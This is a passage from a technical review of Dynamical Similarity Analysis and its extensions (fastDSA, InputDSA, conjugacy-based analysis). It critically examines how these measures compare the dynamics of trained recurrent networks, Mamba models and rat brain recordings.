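Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 systems of each kind, with random parameters and 200 noisy trajectories per system. A linear classifier using the DSA distances identified the kind almost perfectly. Procrustes distance did not separate the kinds, and could not have, because the researchers applied it to average trajectories that they had made identical. The result is good evidence that the noise around an average trajectory carries information about the dynamics and that DSA can extract it. It is weaker evidence that every measure of shape would fail, because some also take noise into account and the researchers didn't include one.

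The other two tests of this kind used a simulated ring attractor. A bump of activity moved round a ring of 100 to 250 neurons. After the simulation, the researchers passed each neuron's activity s through the function

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Raising β from 0.1 to 4 narrowed the bump and bent the ring out of its plane. The function is reversible, so the dynamics remained conjugate at every value of β. Procrustes distance from the least deformed ring rose steadily with β, but the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. The exact DSA distance is zero, and the researchers suggest that approximation and numerical errors explain the nonzero values.

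They then turned the ring into a line by removing neurons at one place. A parameter α set how much of the connection across the gap remained, from 0 for a line to 1 for an intact ring. They measured each network's DSA distance from the network with α = 0. The distance stayed near zero for most of the range, then jumped almost to π/2 at about α = 0.9, as the ring closed. The researchers had expected the jump to come before α = 1 because of the noise.

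DSA works on any series of measurements, and the last tests examined whether it could identify a network's learning rule from the trajectory of its activity or weights during training. The first test used 21 summary statistics from convolutional networks trained with four rules. A linear classifier based on DSA distances identified the rule with 88.5% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a linear classifier in the study that had produced the data.

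In the second case, the researchers trained 50 small three-layer networks with each of four rules and got 89% accuracy. Two of the rules were versions of feedback alignment that DSA could not separate well, and the researchers counted them as one. This makes the task easier, because always guessing feedback alignment would be right half the time. Accuracy also depended on the settings. Averaged over a wide range of delays and ranks, it was about 81% in the first case and 80% in the second.

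### What a score means

A DSA score is a single number for a pair of systems. A high score indicates that their fitted matrices differ but not where they differ.

A researcher could not tell from the distance alone whether two networks share a memory motif. For example, changing diag(0.99, 0.5) to diag(0.79, 0.5) gives a distance of 0.2. After ten steps, the original system still has 90% of a stored value and the altered one has 9%, so it has lost its memory. Changing 0.5 to 0.3 instead also gives a distance of 0.2, but it affects only a component that fades within a few steps anyway. Changing 0.99 to 0.999 makes the memory last ten times as long but gives a distance of only 0.009.

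The score also has no fixed threshold for "same". For the deformed ring, Ostrow and colleagues treated distances of up to 0.12 as indicating equivalent dynamics. In Ostrow and Murphy's lesson, the distance between a random walk and a rotation is 0.10. The two examples use different data, delays and rank, so their scores aren't comparable. A score is easier to interpret alongside others computed with the same settings, such as the distances between networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

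The sampling interval also affects the distance. If we record diag(0.9, 0.5) at every second step, the fitted matrix is diag(0.81, 0.25), which is 0.27 away from the original although the system is the same. We therefore need to record both networks at the same interval, unless we use a later distance that does not depend on the sampling frequency, such as the one in *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (Germain, Flamary and colleagues, 2026).

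Motifs also pose a problem because a MemoryPro trial passes through several regimes, and one matrix fitted to the whole trial has to cover them all. Suppose a quantity stays constant in one period and halves at every step in another. If we fit a single factor to equally large values from both periods, without delays, we get 0.75, which is wrong for both. A researcher can fit the periods separately to narrow a difference between the networks down to one part of the trial, but would still need the methods described earlier to find the fixed points responsible for it.

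Ostrow and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate. Godara and colleagues dispute this, arguing that neither a small nor a large score can establish whether two systems are conjugate.

### Faster comparisons

A single comparison took Ostrow and colleagues between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor. Comparing all 28,680 pairs in a collection of 240 networks would take about ten days at 30 seconds each. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) presented a faster version, fastDSA, in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*.

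One improvement is that fastDSA chooses the rank automatically. It calculates how much each coordinate of the delay-embedded data contributes and keeps those above a threshold. It sets the threshold from the median contribution, assuming that most coordinates are noise. To test this, Behrad and colleagues took a chaotic system with three variables and spread its activity over 128 channels. The method recovered the correct rank of 3, even with moderate noise. When there is hardly any noise, the chosen rank tends to be too high. If the two systems have different ranks, fastDSA uses the larger, because discarding part of the dynamics increased prediction errors more than keeping a little noise did.

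The other improvement is in the search for C. The original software forces C to be exactly orthogonal after every step of the descent. Behrad and colleagues tried three alternatives, two of which let C drift slightly from orthogonality during the search and correct it at the end. They recommend one of these two, the Landing algorithm. On pairs of matrices constructed to match, it found a distance of zero more often than the original optimiser, and it was faster. The third keeps C orthogonal throughout, and it was slower than the original for large matrices.

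Behrad and colleagues repeated the two ring tests, and all three versions gave the same pattern of results as DSA. The new versions needed more steps to converge, but each step took much less time. The paper gives different figures for the overall speedup. In its results section, fastDSA is about 15 times faster on both tests and about 100 times faster in one closer comparison, while the discussion gives a figure of about 150 times for the deformed ring. All of these are consistent with the abstract's claim of "at least an order of magnitude". A fifteenfold speedup would cut the ten days to 16 hours.

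Behrad and colleagues also compared fastDSA with a fast method that uses only eigenvalues. When they added noise to the activity of the ring and line networks, fastDSA detected the change from line to ring at all four noise levels, and the eigenvalue method was less sensitive. They then built two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. FastDSA separated the two systems, while the eigenvalue method had difficulty doing so. Behrad and colleagues attribute this difference to fastDSA's use of eigenvectors.

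That explanation is doubtful. Close to their fixed points, the two systems have the same form as the pair of matrices in the worked example. Both are symmetric, they share their eigenvalues, and a 45-degree rotation aligns them exactly. The direction of the eigenvectors therefore can't explain the difference between the systems, which must come from their nonlinear terms or from how the linear models fit the data.

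FastDSA leaves the choice of delays to the user. For the two nonlinear systems, Behrad and colleagues searched a wide range of settings using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which they acknowledge is slow.

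## Can similarity scores detect composed motifs?

Driscoll and colleagues identify a shared motif by following its fixed points from one task to another. They acknowledge that the network's state may still follow a similar flow in two tasks with different fixed points, which their method would miss. To study such motifs, they suggest recent tools that measure how similar two dynamical systems are, such as DSA.

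In the tests of DSA on ring attractors, each network contained a single known motif, and the researchers changed only that motif. A network that performs several tasks contains many motifs at once. A score that detects composition should show two such networks becoming more similar as they acquire more of the same motifs. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Uniquely Captures How Computations Develop in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tests whether DSA, CKA and Procrustes distance can do this.

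### Mixtures of known attractors

Guilhot and colleagues ran a simpler test on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations. Depending on the value of a constant, the system's state can settle at a single point, settle at one of two points, or keep circling irregularly around two unstable points. They compared nine recordings of these three kinds of behaviour, expressing every measure as a dissimilarity. All the measures gave larger values between kinds than within them, with an average gap of 0.26 for DSA, 0.13 for Procrustes distance and 0.11 for CKA.

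They then took two copies of one recording, added different random noise to each, and halved the noise twice. The underlying dynamics were identical, so the score should have stayed the same. Over 1,400 comparisons, it changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes distance and 0.045 for CKA. A steady score is little evidence that a measure works, because a measure that always returned 0.5 would also be steady. DSA was the steadiest of the three, but its scores were also the furthest from zero, the correct score for two copies of the same system.

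To imitate composition, the researchers compared a noisy recording of one attractor with a mixture of that attractor and another. In three stages, they reduced the noise and the second attractor's share of the mixture. They wanted the score to fall in equal steps, so they measured how well a straight line fitted the results of 8,400 comparisons. R-squared was 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes distance and 0.96 for CKA.

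Three stages give only two drops to compare. If the line was fitted to the three averages, an R-squared of 0.96 means one drop was about 2.1 times the other, and an R-squared of 0.99 means it was about 1.4 times as large. DSA's drops were more even than CKA's, but not equal.

Part of this advantage comes from tuning. Guilhot and colleagues chose the DSA settings (33 delays, six steps apart) that gave the steadiest and most linear results on these same mixtures. CKA and Procrustes distance have no such settings. The researchers report that other settings changed the numbers but not the pattern, and they accept that all three measures already capture what this test predicts. The mixtures also only loosely imitate a network, because they run two attractors at once, whereas a network often uses its motifs one after another.

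### Networks that learn a compound task

The other test used trained networks. Each network received two noisy numbers for 200 time steps and then had to choose one of them. In the Pro task the correct choice was the larger number, and in the Anti task the smaller. The Delay task asked for the larger number after a wait. The compound task combined the last two and asked for the smaller number after a wait. (Guilhot and colleagues call it DelayAnti, but the stimulus disappears before the wait, unlike in Driscoll and colleagues' task of that name.)

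The reference networks learned the compound task from scratch with all their weights free to change. The researchers compared them with networks that had other training histories:

| Trained beforehand on | Weights trained on the compound task | Expected distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| All three subtasks | all | smallest |
| All three subtasks | input weights only | smallest |
| One or two subtasks | input weights only | intermediate |
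| Nothing | input weights only | no firm prediction |
| Nothing | none | largest |

The expected order comes from Driscoll and colleagues' transfer experiments, in which networks learned a new task quickly by reusing motifs they already had. A network that has learned all the subtasks should have all the motifs the reference network built. A network that has learned only some of them has to make up for the missing motifs with its input weights, so its dynamics should resemble the reference less.

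Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks for each history, one for every combination of two architectures, three activation functions, two sizes, two learning rates and three batch sizes. They compared each network only with the reference network that had the same settings, because settings such as the activation function can strongly affect the dynamics. They excluded the 9% of networks that didn't reach 99% accuracy on the compound task.

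Only DSA gave the expected order. The median distance from the fully pre-trained networks was 0.27 to the reference, 0.34 to the partially pre-trained networks and 0.60 to the untrained ones. With CKA and Procrustes distance, no group's distance from the reference differed significantly from that of the fully pre-trained group (all p > 0.7).

The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this order than for others. DSA separated untrained from fully pre-trained networks with a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a measure could do this by detecting any effect of training. The comparison that bears on composition is between partial and full pre-training, and its p-value was 0.016. When the researchers analysed the two architectures separately, it was 0.046 for the GRUs and 0.22 for the plain RNNs. Smaller groups make a real difference harder to detect, so these figures don't refute the result, but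 the effect supporting it is modest.

It is also unclear why CKA and Procrustes distance failed. Guilhot and colleagues speculate that DSA may have found the true dynamics because it is less sensitive to noise.

The expected order may also be wrong for these networks. Guilhot and colleagues took it from earlier work and did not search their own networks for fixed points, so they had no independent record of which motifs each network contained. Their networks had more freedom than those of Driscoll and colleagues, who trained only the weights of the new task's rule input. Guilhot and colleagues trained all the input weights, including those for the two numbers.

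This freedom could let a network that had learned only Pro and Delay perform the compound task without any new recurrent dynamics. For example, if a network chooses the larger of two numbers, exchanging the weights of its two stimulus inputs makes it choose the smaller one, because each number now arrives where the other used to. If training found this kind of solution, we would not expect the network to be further from the reference than a fully pre-trained one. A search for fixed points in the partially pre-trained networks would show whether they lacked a motif or had rerouted their inputs.

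### Accuracy, overlap and the course of training

A similarity measure might pick up differences in activity that don't affect what a network does. To check for this, Guilhot and colleagues tested whether networks with more similar dynamics also had more similar accuracy. They divided training into six windows, from 10–25% of training to 85–100%, and compared networks within each window. With 72 settings and eight training histories, this gave 3,456 pairs of values.

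For DSA, the regression line had a slope of 0.22 and an intercept of 0.40, so the expected distance was 0.40 between two equally accurate networks and 0.51 between two whose accuracy differed by 50 percentage points. The slopes for CKA (−0.08) and Procrustes distance (−0.05) were small and had the wrong sign.

The DSA relationship is real but weak, with an R-squared of 0.12, so differences in accuracy accounted for about an eighth of the variation in distance. The p-value of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ overstates the evidence because the same networks appear in all six windows and the pairs are not independent. Training history alone could produce the relationship. Untrained networks are inaccurate and have unusual dynamics, so mixing them with trained networks gives a positive slope even if differences in accuracy and distance are unrelated within each group. Calculating the slope separately for each training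 history would remove this confound.

Accuracy is a crude proxy for computation. Guilhot and colleagues argue that it is adequate here because such simple tasks don't allow several correct strategies. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* gives reason to doubt this. It describes networks that learned simple tasks, including the three-bit memory task, with a penalty for resembling the usual solution. On a task where a context signal selects which input to add up, the networks found solutions with oscillating dynamics.

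Guilhot and colleagues also tested whether DSA distances shrink gradually as networks share more of their training. For each pair of training histories, they calculated the percentage of tasks in common. A network trained on Pro and then the compound task shares 50% with one trained only on the compound task, and 66% with one trained on Pro, Delay and the compound task. The distances fell into three levels, for full, partial and no overlap. Among networks with partial overlap, sharing more tasks did not reduce the distance. CKA and Procrustes distance behaved similarly, so on this test they did respond to training history.

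The percentages may be a poor scale for detecting composed motifs, because they count tasks rather than motifs. Anti and Delay together contain both parts of the compound task, choosing the smaller number and waiting, while Pro and Delay contain only the waiting. Both pairs receive the same rank because each makes up two of the three subtasks. A sharper test of composition than any of the published comparisons would compare the DSA distances of networks trained on Anti and Delay with those of networks trained on Pro and Delay, much as Driscoll and colleagues compared learning speeds.

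As the reference networks learned the compound task, they became more similar to the fully pre-trained ones. Networks without pre-training started out close to the reference and ended up further from it. Among the partially pre-trained networks, similarity again did not change gradually with the number of subtasks. Neither CKA nor Procrustes distance showed these trends. Guilhot and colleagues conclude that representations seem to develop in fairly discrete blocks. But this discreteness could come from the measure instead of the networks, since the DSA distance also jumped when Ostrow and colleagues gradually closed a line attractor into a ring.

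### Does Mamba learn like a reservoir?

Guilhot and colleagues then used the compound task to study Mamba, a state space model that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. A state space model is a type of sequence model whose hidden state follows a linear rule, and in Mamba the coefficients of this rule depend on the current input. The researchers trained 64 small Mamba models for each training history. These models learned the compound task 2.7 times faster than the RNNs, and 99% mastered it.

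Their DSA distances did not follow the order seen in RNNs. Untrained models were about as close to the reference as fully pre-trained ones (p = 0.75), and partially pre-trained models were significantly closer. Only the models that had learned the compound task through their input weights alone stood out as different.

Training seemed to leave Mamba's hidden dynamics mostly unchanged, so Guilhot and colleagues propose an exploratory hypothesis that Mamba learns simple tasks as a reservoir network does. In a reservoir network, the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the layer that reads out the network's activity. They say the hypothesis needs more detailed analysis.

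The researchers' own data count against the strict version of the reservoir hypothesis. In a true reservoir, training does not alter the hidden states, so every similarity measure should treat trained and untrained models alike. But CKA and Procrustes distance separated untrained from fully pre-trained Mamba models, with p-values near 10⁻²⁶, so training did change the hidden activity. The hypothesis could still hold in a weaker form, in which training changes the shape of the activity but leaves the rule behind it much the same. DSA detected no difference, but that is limited support for the weaker form, particularly because the researchers had tuned DSA's settings on Lorenz attractors.

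The hypothesis still appears to be untested in late 2026. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) comes closest, proving that in the setting it analyses, training steadily increases the alignment between Mamba's gating weights and certain features of the input. Those weights help determine how much of the old state each input replaces, so in that setting training changes the recurrence. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) compares the dynamics of actual reservoirs on reinforcement learning tasks but does not include Mamba. A direct test would be to freeze Mamba's recurrent layers at their random starting values and train only the layers after them. If the models still learned the compound task as quickly, they would not need to change their hidden dynamics to learn it.

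### From a score to a motif

Later researchers have relied on DSA's reported advantage. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* cites DSA's robustness to noise and its ability to find behaviourally relevant differences as reasons to prefer it to CKA and Procrustes distance. The study measures how much networks' solutions vary by averaging the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) averages DSA distances over 12 tasks and all pairs of training runs. Such averages can suggest that one group of networks is more uniform than another, but they can't identify a motif the networks share.

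Guilhot and colleagues' experiment can't do so either. They computed DSA from the 20 main directions of variation in the whole network's activity during the stimulus period only. The Delay task differs from Pro only after the stimulus ends, so the memory motif was not in use during the recordings they compared. A network may prepare for the wait while the stimulus is on, and DSA could detect that preparation, but it could not compare the memories themselves from these recordings.

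DSA may also be unable to detect the "anti" motif, for a reason that better data would not fix. Suppose a network's state h has two coordinates and the stimulus s is a unit vector. One network follows

h(t+1) = 0.8h(t) + 0.2s

and another follows

h(t+1) = 0.8h(t) − 0.2s

Starting from zero, the first network's state approaches s and the second's approaches −s. Because they have the same output weights, the networks respond in opposite directions. But the second network's path for a stimulus at 30 degrees is the same as the first network's path for a stimulus at 210 degrees. Over a full circle of stimuli, the two recordings contain the same set of paths, so DSA fits the same matrix to both and gives a distance of zero. CKA and Procrustes distance also rate the networks as identical, because rotating one network's states by 180 degrees makes them match the other's on every trial.

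All three measures are unaffected by rotations, but in this example the computation is a rotation. To tell the two networks apart, a measure would have to include how the stimulus enters or how the state maps to the outputs. A difference in DSA distance between networks with and without Anti training could therefore come from something other than the reversal, such as how well each network averages its noisy inputs.

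*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* uses DSA for a purpose closer to finding motifs. Its users fit models to simulated activity from a trained network, then use DSA to check whether a model has reproduced features such as fixed points without adding or losing any. The check is useful for ranking models, and the paper notes that relative distances usually matter more than absolute ones. A poor score doesn't show which fixed point is missing, and by Godara and colleagues' argument, a model with a good score may still be missing one.

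### Comparing one task period at a time

Driscoll and colleagues consider task periods the right scale for identifying motifs, so applying DSA to each period separately would tie its scores more closely to motifs. It would also reveal differences that a whole-trial score can hide. One network might halve a quantity at every step of the stimulus period and hold it constant in the memory period, while another does the reverse. Fitting a single factor to the whole trial gives 0.75 for both networks, as in the earlier example, so the distance between them is zero. Fitting a factor to each period shows that the networks differ by 0.5 in both periods.

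The memory period is the easiest to interpret because every trial then has the same input, whereas in the stimulus period DSA has to describe the dynamics under many inputs with one matrix. But short periods limit how much history DSA can use. Guilhot and colleagues' 33 delays span 192 steps, which almost fills their 200-step stimulus period but would not fit into the 100-step wait in their test trials or the 25-step response. The recordings also need a little noise, because a state that stays at a fixed point gives no information about the flow around it.

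The most direct study of this kind is *Heterogeneous Effect of Input and Task-optimization on the Dynamics of RNNs*, by Fakharian, Ghalambor and colleagues (2025). They trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain RNNs on four tasks: a go/no-go task, a delayed comparison, a context-dependent decision, and the combination of probabilistic evidence. All four tasks had the same sequence of fixation, stimulus, delay and decision periods. The researchers applied DSA to each period, placed the networks on a two-dimensional map according to the resulting distances, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could separate groups on the map.

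Two comparisons were made for every pair of tasks. The first compared trained networks with untrained ones that received the same inputs, to test whether the map separated networks by task or by training. The second compared trained networks receiving their usual inputs with trained networks receiving random noise. If learning to remember had produced dynamics that didn't depend on the input, the dynamics during the delay period should have looked similar in both cases.

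The results varied widely with the architecture and the pair of tasks. When the researchers combined all the results in a further map, the structure of the input was the main factor that organised the map. Similar scores in two delay periods may therefore reflect similar inputs rather than a shared memory motif. Any such comparison needs untrained networks with the same inputs as a control, or a method that separates the inputs from the recurrent dynamics, such as the one Huang and Rajan (2026) describe in *InputDSA*.

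This finding is compatible with the theory of motifs, in which each motif is specific to a particular input. Random noise gives a network inputs it never received in training, so there is no reason to expect its memory motif to persist. The study also did not compare its scores with the networks' fixed points, so it can't show whether networks with low delay-period distances had the same attractors.

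Hazelden and Shea-Brown also analyzed networks period by period, using a measure of how a network's dynamics affect learning. For each of 15 tasks, they gradually moved the fixation input between its memory and response values and found bands where the measure rose. They note that these bands show where the dynamics change with the input, but that establishing motif reuse would require further analysis of each task.

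Researchers also need to know in advance which periods should match, and task descriptions don't determine this. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) divides MemoryPro and MemoryAnti into periods and treats their response periods as different components, because the correct response relates differently to the stimulus in each task. The paper notes that other divisions are possible and that networks trained on several tasks seem to use a common response component. Driscoll and colleagues' two-task network used a common component by reversing the direction earlier, during the stimulus.

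Fixed points can supply the expected matches instead. Driscoll and colleagues have already identified the memory motifs for several tasks in a single network, and these give clear predictions for DSA:

| Memory periods to compare | Attractors found | Expected DSA distance |
|---|---|---|
| ReactCategoryPro and ReactCategoryAnti | the same two points | low |
| IntegrationModality1 and IntegrationModality2 | the same continuous attractor | low |
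| ReactCategoryPro and IntegrationModality1 | two points, and a continuous attractor | high |

No rotation can turn two separate points into a continuous attractor, so this test avoids the problem with the anti motif. Repeating Driscoll and colleagues' lesion of the category-memory units would make the test stricter. If DSA can detect individual motifs, the distance between the intact and lesioned networks should be large during the memory period of ReactCategoryPro and small during the memory period of IntegrationModality1.

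## When do similarity scores mislead, and what repairs have been proposed?

DSA fits each recording with a rule of the form x(t+1) = Ax(t), which has no input term. If an input drives the network during the recording, the fit treats the input's behaviour as part of the network's own dynamics. Two identical networks can then look different because they received different inputs.

Take a single unit that follows

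x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

We can drive the unit first with noise that is independent from one step to the next, and then with a slower signal that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and adds fresh noise. Fitting a single factor to each recording, without delays, gives 0.50 for the first and 0.97 for the second. These values suggest that the unit's memory lasts no more than two steps in one case and almost thirty in the other. Adding delays to the second fit would give eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.9, but nothing would show that the 0.9 belongs to the input.

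### Fitting the input separately

InputDSA, the extension by Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, fits the rule

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

A describes the network's intrinsic dynamics, and B describes how the input enters the network. For the unit above, both recordings now give A = 0.5 and B = 1.

To compare two networks, InputDSA uses their controllability matrices:

K = (B, AB, A²B, …)

The first block of K is the state one step after a unit pulse of input, the next block is the state after two steps, and so on. For the single unit these are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The distance is

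min over C of ‖CK₁ − K₂‖_F²

C is orthogonal, as in DSA, but it appears on only one side because K lists states rather than a rule. A standard formula therefore gives the best C in about a millisecond, while DSA's search takes about a second. Once C is known, comparing the two A matrices gives a state distance and comparing the two B matrices gives an input distance.

Including the input doesn't solve the problem of the "anti" motif. In the earlier example, the same stimulus moved two networks in opposite directions, and they gave opposite responses. Their B matrices have opposite signs, but C = −I flips the sign of one and makes the controllability matrices match, so the distance is still zero. To tell these networks apart, a measure would have to align the inputs and the output weights with the same C.

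### Recordings that miss part of the network

Experimenters record only some of a circuit's neurons, and this causes trouble for B. Suppose we can see x but not z, and the input reaches only z:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + z(t)
z(t+1) = 0.8z(t) + u(t)

Substituting the second line into the first gives

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t−1) + 0.8u(t−2) + 0.64u(t−3) + …

Regressing x on its own past and the past inputs gives input weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. These weights reflect how fast the hidden unit decays, but the regression includes them in B.

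Huang and colleagues avoid this with subspace identification, a technique from control engineering. It first removes the part of the future recordings that future inputs explain, then keeps only what past recordings and inputs can predict of the rest. This also removes most of the measurement noise, which the past cannot predict. Because the past can affect the future only through the network's state, the remaining signal reveals that state, including its hidden components. Reducing the signal to r coordinates gives an estimated state at each time, and an ordinary regression on those states gives A and B.

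They tested this on simulated RNNs with 20 units, observing two of the units. They combined two A matrices with two B matrices to make four systems and recorded each one four times with different inputs. Silhouette scores measured how well the distances grouped recordings with the same A or the same B.

| Fit | Score for grouping by A | Score for grouping by B |
|---|---|---|
| No input (DSA) | 0.60 | none |
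| Input, ordinary regression | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Input, subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These scores come from one set of random systems, but subspace identification was consistently best over 100 sets. The ordinary fits did better at grouping by A than the table may suggest, since Huang and colleagues note that a score of 0.7 can occur even with perfect linear separation, but the score of 0.19 is a real failure. When they enlarged the systems to as many as 1,000 units and still observed only two, the state scores declined gradually for every method, while the input score from subspace identification stayed high.

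Researchers often don't know the true input to a brain circuit and have to use a substitute, such as the stimulus or the animal's movements. Huang and colleagues corrupted the inputs in ten ways, and the resulting distances mostly kept a correlation above 0.75 with the correct ones until the error was as large as the signal. They also tried substitutes on RNNs that had learned to reach for targets. The state distances correlated strongly with the correct ones even when the substitute was random numbers, but the input distances did so only when the substitute resembled the real input. Random numbers contain no information about the input, so the state comparison apparently didn't need much correction in this task.

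A poor substitute for the input can still distort the fitted matrices. In the earlier example of a single unit with a slow input, if the input measurements contain independent noise with the same variance as the input, ordinary regression gives A = 0.88 and B = 0.19 instead of the true values of 0.5 and 1. The noise hides part of the input's effect, and the regression assigns that part to the state because the state is correlated with the true input. Huang and colleagues saw the same bias in their fits.

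### Agents that track an odour

Huang and colleagues trained 15 RNNs by reinforcement learning to steer a simulated fly to the source of an odour in turbulent wind. At each step the network received the local wind direction and odour concentration. The five best networks found the source in 20% to 65% of test episodes, and the five worst never found it.

The successful and failed networks differed in their input-driven dynamics but not significantly in their intrinsic dynamics. By the end of training, the successful networks responded to inputs in similar ways, while the failed ones varied more. The singular values of B also fell off more slowly in the successful networks, so the inputs acted directly on more dimensions of the state. DSA does not compare B, so it could not have traced the difference to the input-driven dynamics.

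Each group had only five networks. A fly's path also determines what it smells, so a network whose fly rarely meets the plume provides little data on how it responds to odour. Some of the variety among the failed networks could therefore be error in estimating B. Playing the same recorded series of odours and winds to all 15 networks would remove this problem.

### A change of dynamics within a trial

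The most interesting use of InputDSA for studying motifs is on data from Luo and colleagues, who recorded from six frontal and striatal brain regions while rats listened to sound pulses from their left and right and then turned towards the side with more pulses. The dataset has 12 rats and 115 sessions, with a median of 327 neurons and 455 trials per session. Huang and colleagues analysed data from the four rats with more than 15 sessions each.

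They divided the stimulus period at what Luo and colleagues call the neural time of commitment, when the animal has in effect made its choice. For the input, they counted the pulses from each side in every 50-millisecond bin. They smoothed the neural activity, reduced it to three coordinates, and fitted a model of rank 6 with five delays to each of the two parts.

After the moment of commitment, A increased in overall size and B decreased. The eigenvalues of A also indicated slower decay, so activity lasted longer without input. Huang and colleagues also calculated a controllability energy, the Frobenius norm of KKᵀ, which measures how strongly inputs can move the state. It fell in all four rats, by a median of 47.6% (standard error 15.2 percentage points; p < 0.001 in three rats and p < 0.05 in the fourth). Ordinary regression with inputs did not show these changes, a failure that Huang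 and colleagues attribute to the unrecorded neurons.

The InputDSA paper concludes that the rats' brains switch from collecting evidence, which depends on the input, to holding a decision, which depends on the circuit itself. Luo and colleagues had already proposed this switch and located it from the neural activity. The result therefore shows that InputDSA can detect an expected change, but it is weaker as independent evidence for that change.

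The pulse counts also only approximate the input that the recorded regions receive. If another region starts to block the pulses after commitment, the approximation gets worse, and the fitted A should grow while B shrinks, which is the pattern Huang and colleagues found. The rat would still have stopped using the pulses, but the switch would have happened outside the recorded regions.

A change in the fitted matrices also doesn't require a new motif. In the earlier one-unit network, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u), a small input u changes the next state by about u when the state is at 0, but by only about 0.08u when it is at the attractor near 0.957. Sensitivity to the input drops twelvefold because the state has moved, although the weights and fixed points are the same. This accounts for only half of the rat result, because activity in the rats also lasted longer, whereas disturbances near the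 unit's attractor fade faster.

InputDSA also cannot describe how inputs select motifs in trained networks, because it assumes that inputs simply add to the state, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In a linear rule, a constant input moves the fixed point but leaves the eigenvalues of A unchanged. In the one-unit network, however, an input of u = 1 removes two of the three fixed points. InputDSA also cannot estimate B from a task period with constant inputs, because u never varies. Researchers studying memory periods still have to fit each period separately, and InputDSA is most useful when inputs fluctuate, as the pulses do.

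### Equivalent systems with a large distance

Even when the systems receive no inputs, DSA may test for the wrong kind of similarity. Godara and colleagues argue that an orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for topological conjugacy.

To see why it isn't necessary, compare

A₁ = diag(0.9, 0.5), and A₂ with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5)

The relabelling h(x, y) = (x − 2.5y, y) turns every trajectory of the first system into a trajectory of the second, so the two are conjugate. But h slants the plane, which no rotation or reflection can do, so the best orthogonal alignment still leaves a distance of 0.85. If we replace the 1 in A₂ with 10, the systems remain conjugate but the distance rises to 9.8. In the earlier example, a distance of only 0.2 separated a system that kept 90% of a stored value from one that kept 9%.

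DSA's usual rescaling to equal variance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the second recording is just the first one passed through h, the rescaled recordings differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the distance is zero. But if each system has its own noise, equally strong in both coordinates, the distance between the rescaled matrices is still 0.25.

More generally, Godara and colleagues show that a relabelling corresponds to a unitary alignment (the complex counterpart of an orthogonal one) only if it preserves the measure on the state space. In ordinary coordinates, this means that it can't stretch or compress volumes, as most relabellings do.

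Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, had already objected that DSA can give conjugate systems a nonzero score. Glaz proposes comparing systems in the coordinates of their Koopman eigenfunctions, each of which is multiplied by its own eigenvalue at every step. In those coordinates A₂ becomes diag(0.9, 0.5), the same as A₁. The method measures the mismatch between eigenvalues and the mismatch between trajectories. When two systems are not conjugate, the alignment that minimises one mismatch generally doesn't minimise the other, so the final score accounts for the possible trade-offs.

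### Different systems with a distance of zero

Godara and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a standard example from ergodic theory. In both systems, a state is a sequence of symbols that is endless in both directions, and the update rule moves the whole sequence one place. One system uses two symbols and the other uses three.

A sequence is a fixed point if all its symbols are the same, so the first system has two fixed points and the second has three. They can't be conjugate. (In the version that Godara and colleagues use, each state also has a two-valued component that never changes, which doubles both counts.)

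Their Koopman operators are nevertheless equivalent. Each step replaces the symbol at position 5 with the one from position 6, so the operator turns a function of the symbol at position 5 into the same function of position 6, then position 7, and so on. All functions except the constants can be built from such chains, and each system has countably infinitely many of them. Pairing the chains of one system with those of the other therefore gives a unitary alignment with no remaining error.

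This pairing matches functions, but no matching of states produces it. Relabelling states always turns the product of two functions into the product of their relabelled versions. An arbitrary pairing of chains might not preserve products in this way, and DSA doesn't check whether it does.

The example settles the mathematical question, but it involves chaotic systems with periodic points of every length, and exact operators with infinitely many dimensions. The networks in which researchers have found motifs have far simpler dynamics. Experiments are needed to measure how often DSA gives a near-zero distance between trained networks with different attractors.

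### Searching only among relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which allows only alignments that come from a relabelling of states. The user supplies a family of candidate relabellings h_θ. For each one, the method calculates the matrix P_θ that describes its effect on the measured functions. If F and G are the fitted matrices of the two systems, the score is

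min over θ of ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖_F / ‖P_θ‖_F

For the two matrices above, with F = A₁ and G = A₂, we could use the family h_θ(x, y) = (x + θy, y). The score is then |0.4θ + 1| / √(2 + θ²). It is 0.71 at θ = 0 and zero at θ = −2.5, so CSA shows that the systems are conjugate and identifies the relabelling. If the family included only positive θ, the score would never fall below 0.4, and we would wrongly conclude that the systems differ.

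The researchers tested CSA on the logistic map, x(t+1) = kx(t)(1 − x(t)), whose behaviour ranges from settling at a point to chaos as k increases from 2 to 4. They calculated the distances between maps with ten values of k, then changed how they described one map in each pair and checked whether the pattern of distances stayed the same. In one test they replaced each state x with x + θ sin(πx). As θ increased to 0.30, the correlation between the old and new distances fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA.

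Another test left the states unchanged but described one side of the comparison with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA, and the normalised errors were 0.212 and 0.741. This is a fair test of whether a method recognises the same system in two descriptions, but a careful user of DSA would choose the same functions for both systems.

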